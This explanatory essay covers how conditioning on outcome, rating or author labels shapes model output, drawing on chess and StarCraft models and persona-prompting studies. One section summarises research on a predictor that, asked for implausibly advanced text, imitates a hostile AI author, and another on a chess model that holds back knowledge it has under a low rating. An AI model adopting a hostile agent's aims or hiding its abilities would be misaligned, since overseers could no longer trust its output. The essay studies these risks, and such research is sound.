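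The objection is most convincing for requests in ordinary language, because an assistant can reason about how to meet them. It is much weaker for trained labels, because the model is trained to predict which texts received the label, and a more capable model does this more accurately. If 39% of the answers with 500 votes are jokes, a better model will come closer to writing jokes 39% of the time. It might be able to predict that most jokes fail, but the training objective doesn't reward it for using that information.

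## Language models prompted with an author

The text of a forum answer can influence the votes it later receives. It is also evidence of who wrote it, but it can't change who that was, because the writer exists before the first word. A prompt that attributes a text to a Nobel laureate in chemistry is therefore different from one that says the text received 500 upvotes.

Let w be the author. If the labels in the training data are always true and the model learns them perfectly, it predicts

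P(a | s, w) = π_w(a | s)

where π_w is the policy that this author followed. Conditioning on a result can favour actions that were merely lucky, whereas conditioning on an author selects one of the policies in the data, with its lucky and unlucky days together. For the same reason, an author label passes Paster and colleagues' test for achievable targets, provided that luck treats all authors alike.

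A model that copies π_w should then get w's average result. This improves on the data only if the label correlates with skill and the model can reproduce that skill. Some results also depend on who the author is, apart from the text. A famous novelist's books sell partly because of the name on the cover, and a model that writes equally good prose would not get the sales that come from the name.

### Ratings and results in games

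Games are a good test because their players have a measured skill. A rating rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. In the Elo system used in chess, a player rated R who meets an opponent rated R′ has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

A player with a 200-point advantage has an expected score of 76%. If there are no draws, judging by a single game would identify the wrong player as stronger 24% of the time. Over 25 games, the weaker player wins the majority only about 0.2% of the time. A rating summarises many games, so luck in any one of them hardly affects it.

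Matchmaking makes the result of a game an even poorer label. Online services pair players of similar strength, so beginners win about half their games and so do experts. Suppose half of the recorded games are between experts and half between beginners. In a certain position, experts play the sound move 90% of the time and beginners 30%. At both levels, the sound move wins 55% of games and anything else wins 45%. A model trained on these games would behave as follows:

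| Label given to the model | Plays the sound move |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Win | 65% |
| Expert | 90% |
| Expert and win | 92% |

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair et al., 2023) reports a similar result in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time. The researchers trained a model on 1.4 million games by human players in the top 22%, giving it each player's rating, and set the rating to its highest value when the model played. They also trained an agent with each game's result as a label and asked it to win. They noticed no difference, and the agent seemed to ignore the label.

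They blame unpredictable opponents and the method's inability to combine good parts of different games. Matchmaking is probably another reason. As they point out elsewhere, the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

Labelling games by player rating also made it possible to keep the weaker players' games. Imitating all players gave a win rate of 84% against a strong built-in opponent, while imitating only players rated above 6,000 gave 65%, because so few games remained. The best of these results, 89%, came from training on all the games and then briefly on those won by players rated above 6,200. The gain from that last step suggests that using the highest rating label had not drawn out everything the data contained about top play.

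### A rating of 2500 without the skill

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured how well a model lives up to its label. They trained a chess model called Allie on 91 million online games. The rating enters as a blend of two learned inputs, "weak" at 500 and "strong" at 3000, so a rating of 1750 is half of each. Allie then played thousands of games against people, and the researchers worked out its strength from the results:

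| Version of Allie | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Label matches the opponent, moves sampled | 1134 | 2136 |
| Label fixed at 2500, most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Label matches the opponent, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weak players, the model played at almost exactly the rating on its label. Against players rated 2500, it fell 364 points short, although it predicted human moves better than earlier chess models did. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over a whole game. Suppose an expert blunders once in 200 moves and an imitator once in 40. They differ on only 2% of moves, but in a 40-move game the expert has an 18% chance of blundering and the imitator 64%.

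Adding search closed the gap. The search looked ahead from each position using Allie's estimates of who was winning, which came only from human games, and looked further where a human would have thought for longer. Conditioning on the label had produced the right kind of player, but strong players calculate, and a network that produces each move in one pass could not fully reproduce the results.

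The second row of the table shows an easier improvement, which is to play the most probable move instead of sampling. *Transcendence* (2024) used this effect without any labels and showed that a model trained only on games below a rating cap can play above the cap. The likely reason is that players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move, so the most common move is better than a typical player's. Conditioning on an author label reproduces that author's mistakes too.

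Operators can also ask for an author who doesn't exist. Allie's scale stops at the level of top professionals, but *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Maia-3's rating input as linear up to 5000. Near 5000, the network has no games to imitate and has to extrapolate.

A model that plays badly when given a low rating may lack the knowledge to play better, or may just not use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Maia-2, another model that takes the player's rating as input, using positions where the model blundered with a low rating and found the best move with a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns that activity into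 a move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The retraining supplied the correct moves, so it shows that the original network contained the information, not that it was close to using it. Still, a weak label evidently changes how the model uses what it has learned. A strong label can help the model use that information but can't provide anything it hasn't learned.

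### Language models as models of agents

A language model can also receive a rating as ordinary text. In *UniMaia* (2026), GPT-3.5 received game records with the players' ratings in the header and matched 54% to 57% of the human moves. Most text has no such header, so a language model has to infer what kind of author wrote it.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. In Andreas's view, models form them because they help predict the next word. For example, after a sentence claiming that rutabagas are sentient, a model predicts better if it can guess what else such a writer believes.

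In a small experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes all of them, including those that contradict each other. Each of 10,000 articles lists ten statements that its author believes, without naming the author's type. Of the articles generated by a small network trained on this encyclopedia, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B and 36% could only have come from type O.

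By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could predict the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for type A, 89% of the text the network generated matched that type. The network could imitate an author with a consistent view of this small world, although the network as a whole had no such view.

Andreas cites a test of real models that used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. One prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had thought carefully about them, and included truthful answers to unrelated questions. This prompt raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions, so the model must already have been able to produce the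 better answers. The professor's name alone may have had little effect, because the first prompt also supplied examples and a stated aim.

### Who else writes under that heading

A chess site assigns ratings by a fixed rule, but anyone can put a professor's name on a text. Suppose that four documents in 10,000 have the heading "Lecture notes by a Nobel laureate in chemistry". One is genuine, and the other three come from novels or parodies or are falsely attributed. A perfect predictor given this heading writes expert text 1/(1 + 3) = 25% of the time. A rarer heading gives the same result if the genuine and false versions become rarer in the same proportion.

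Adding details to the prompt can raise or lower the chance of expert text. If 90% of the genuine notes and 1% of the false ones include a university web address, adding the address raises the chance to 97%. If 10% of the genuine notes and 60% of the false ones call their author "world-famous", adding that phrase instead lowers the chance to about 5%. Praising the author may make a prompt worse, since real experts seldom introduce themselves that way.

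The text a model generates also changes the probability it assigns to each possible author. Suppose that, given the prompt, the author is 90% likely to be an expert and 10% likely to be a novice, and that experts make a mistake in 1% of paragraphs and novices in 10%. After one mistake, the probability of an expert drops to 47%, and after a second it drops to 8%. A paragraph without mistakes multiplies the odds of an expert by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so it takes about 24 of them to make up for one mistake.

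This would do no harm in a perfect predictor, which would still write as an expert in 90% of documents. A real model makes mistakes that the expert would not have made, then continues as if the writer often made them. This error resembles the delusions described earlier, except that the model is wrong about who is writing. Training with a label that is always true, like Allie's rating, largely prevents it.

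Even a correct guess about the author doesn't give the model the author's private knowledge. Ordinary training also makes the signs of expertise easier to learn than the expertise itself. Technical vocabulary appears in almost every sentence an expert writes, so it affects many predictions, while the correctness of a calculation may affect the prediction of only a few digits.

### Texts that need an explanation

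*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when a prompt describes a text that is unlikely to exist. The paper calls a prompt an observation conditional. The prompt conditions the model on a certain text having appeared but cannot make the text's claims true, so the model has to infer what state of the world would best explain the text.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example with GPT-3.5. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of a real research group and the words "Technical Report" to the heading, it wrote as if it were presenting a solution. The new heading made such a document more plausible, but the researchers note that they could not tell whether the result was the model's best attempt at solving the problem.

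A future date has the same weakness. An article dated 2050 could be a real article from 2050, but in data collected before then it is more likely to be fiction. Hubinger and colleagues gave newspaper articles to an early GPT-3.5 model and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected those dated after 2022 and accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues took the results as only weak evidence that the model treated future articles as fiction.

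One proposal is to attach the true date and web address to every training text, so that an operator can enter a future date in a field that was always accurate in training. Describing more evidence in the prompt, such as news coverage of the text on several days, would also make a parody less likely. But if the evidence is too improbable, the model may treat the text as a prompt and write more of it.

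The most likely author of an extremely good text may also be one the operator didn't intend. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but of a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for research so advanced that its most likely author is a powerful AI with hostile aims, because a good predictor's output would then approximate what that AI would write.

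Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that such an AI already exists, and assumes it could produce any evidence the prompt describes. If humans had a 1% chance of producing the requested text, the probability that the AI is the author is about 1%. If humans had a one in a million chance, it is about 99%. Adding to the prompt that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories makes a future AI less likely, but doesn't rule out one that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the limit of what an operator can safely request this way is roughly what humans could plausibly have written.

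The argument concerns an ideal predictor, and a model that fails to account for snow in July is far from ideal. Still, there is a little evidence that models take the possibility of an AI author into account. One GPT-3.5 model ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. When Hubinger and colleagues asked for the author at the top of the essay instead, the model named a person called Sophia. They caution that the model's training as an assistant may have encouraged it to attribute the first essay to an AI.

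### Tests of expert personas

Recent experiments mostly use a simpler author label, such as the instruction "You are a world-class physics expert". Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, tested such personas on difficult academic questions. The six models included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to the summary page *Basil et al 2025*. Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy. Personas of experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did.

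In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another language model scored the answers out of 5. With the best-matched roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed (4.05 to 4.01). Roles helped slightly with requests for advice and hurt more when the user wanted an explanation. We would expect this pattern if the signs of expertise are easier to copy than the substance, though the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of harm.

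The broadest test is by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and ran each task with and without the role on eight models. Language models graded most qualities against checklists, while a program checked explicit instructions such as word limits and required phrases. These are the changes for five of the models, in percentage points:

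| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

The drop in following instructions is by far the clearest result. In one example, a model playing a cardiologist wrote a more expert guideline for treating heart failure, but broke the formatting rules and made up a reference. Real guidelines follow the conventions of their profession, so a model given an author label may follow those conventions instead of the user's. The score for unsupported detail changed by less than 2.5 points in every model and improved slightly in two, although Ji and colleagues also conclude that personas increase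 such detail.

The gains in correctness seem to conflict with Basil and colleagues' results. Open-ended tasks give a model more chances to add correct points than exam questions, which have one answer. A language model used as a grader may also give some credit for sounding like an expert.

### How post-training changes the default author

Before post-training, a language model writes like a mixture of people on the internet, so naming a careful professor in the prompt can raise its standard considerably. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, which is trained to answer well even when the prompt names nobody. Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter "less today" than people assumed when language models first appeared.

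This would explain why an expert label barely improves accuracy while a toddler label still reduces it. The same asymmetry appears in chess, where conditioning on a low rating suppresses knowledge that Maia-2 has, but conditioning on a high rating can't give Allie the ability to calculate.

But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and a persona is an instruction. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas help with tasks that depend on tone or safety and hurt those that depend on recalling facts. According to Search Engine Journal, the models tuned most heavily to follow instructions had both the largest gains and the largest losses. In one small reasoning model, five accuracy scores ranged from 44 to 61 without expert personas and from 28 to 41 with them. Randomly chosen prompts lowered the scores about as much, so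 the expert role itself may not have been the cause.

Basil and colleagues recommend spending the effort on instructions specific to the task. Asking a model to check the units in a calculation is more direct than telling it "You are a physicist", because physicists often, but not always, check units.
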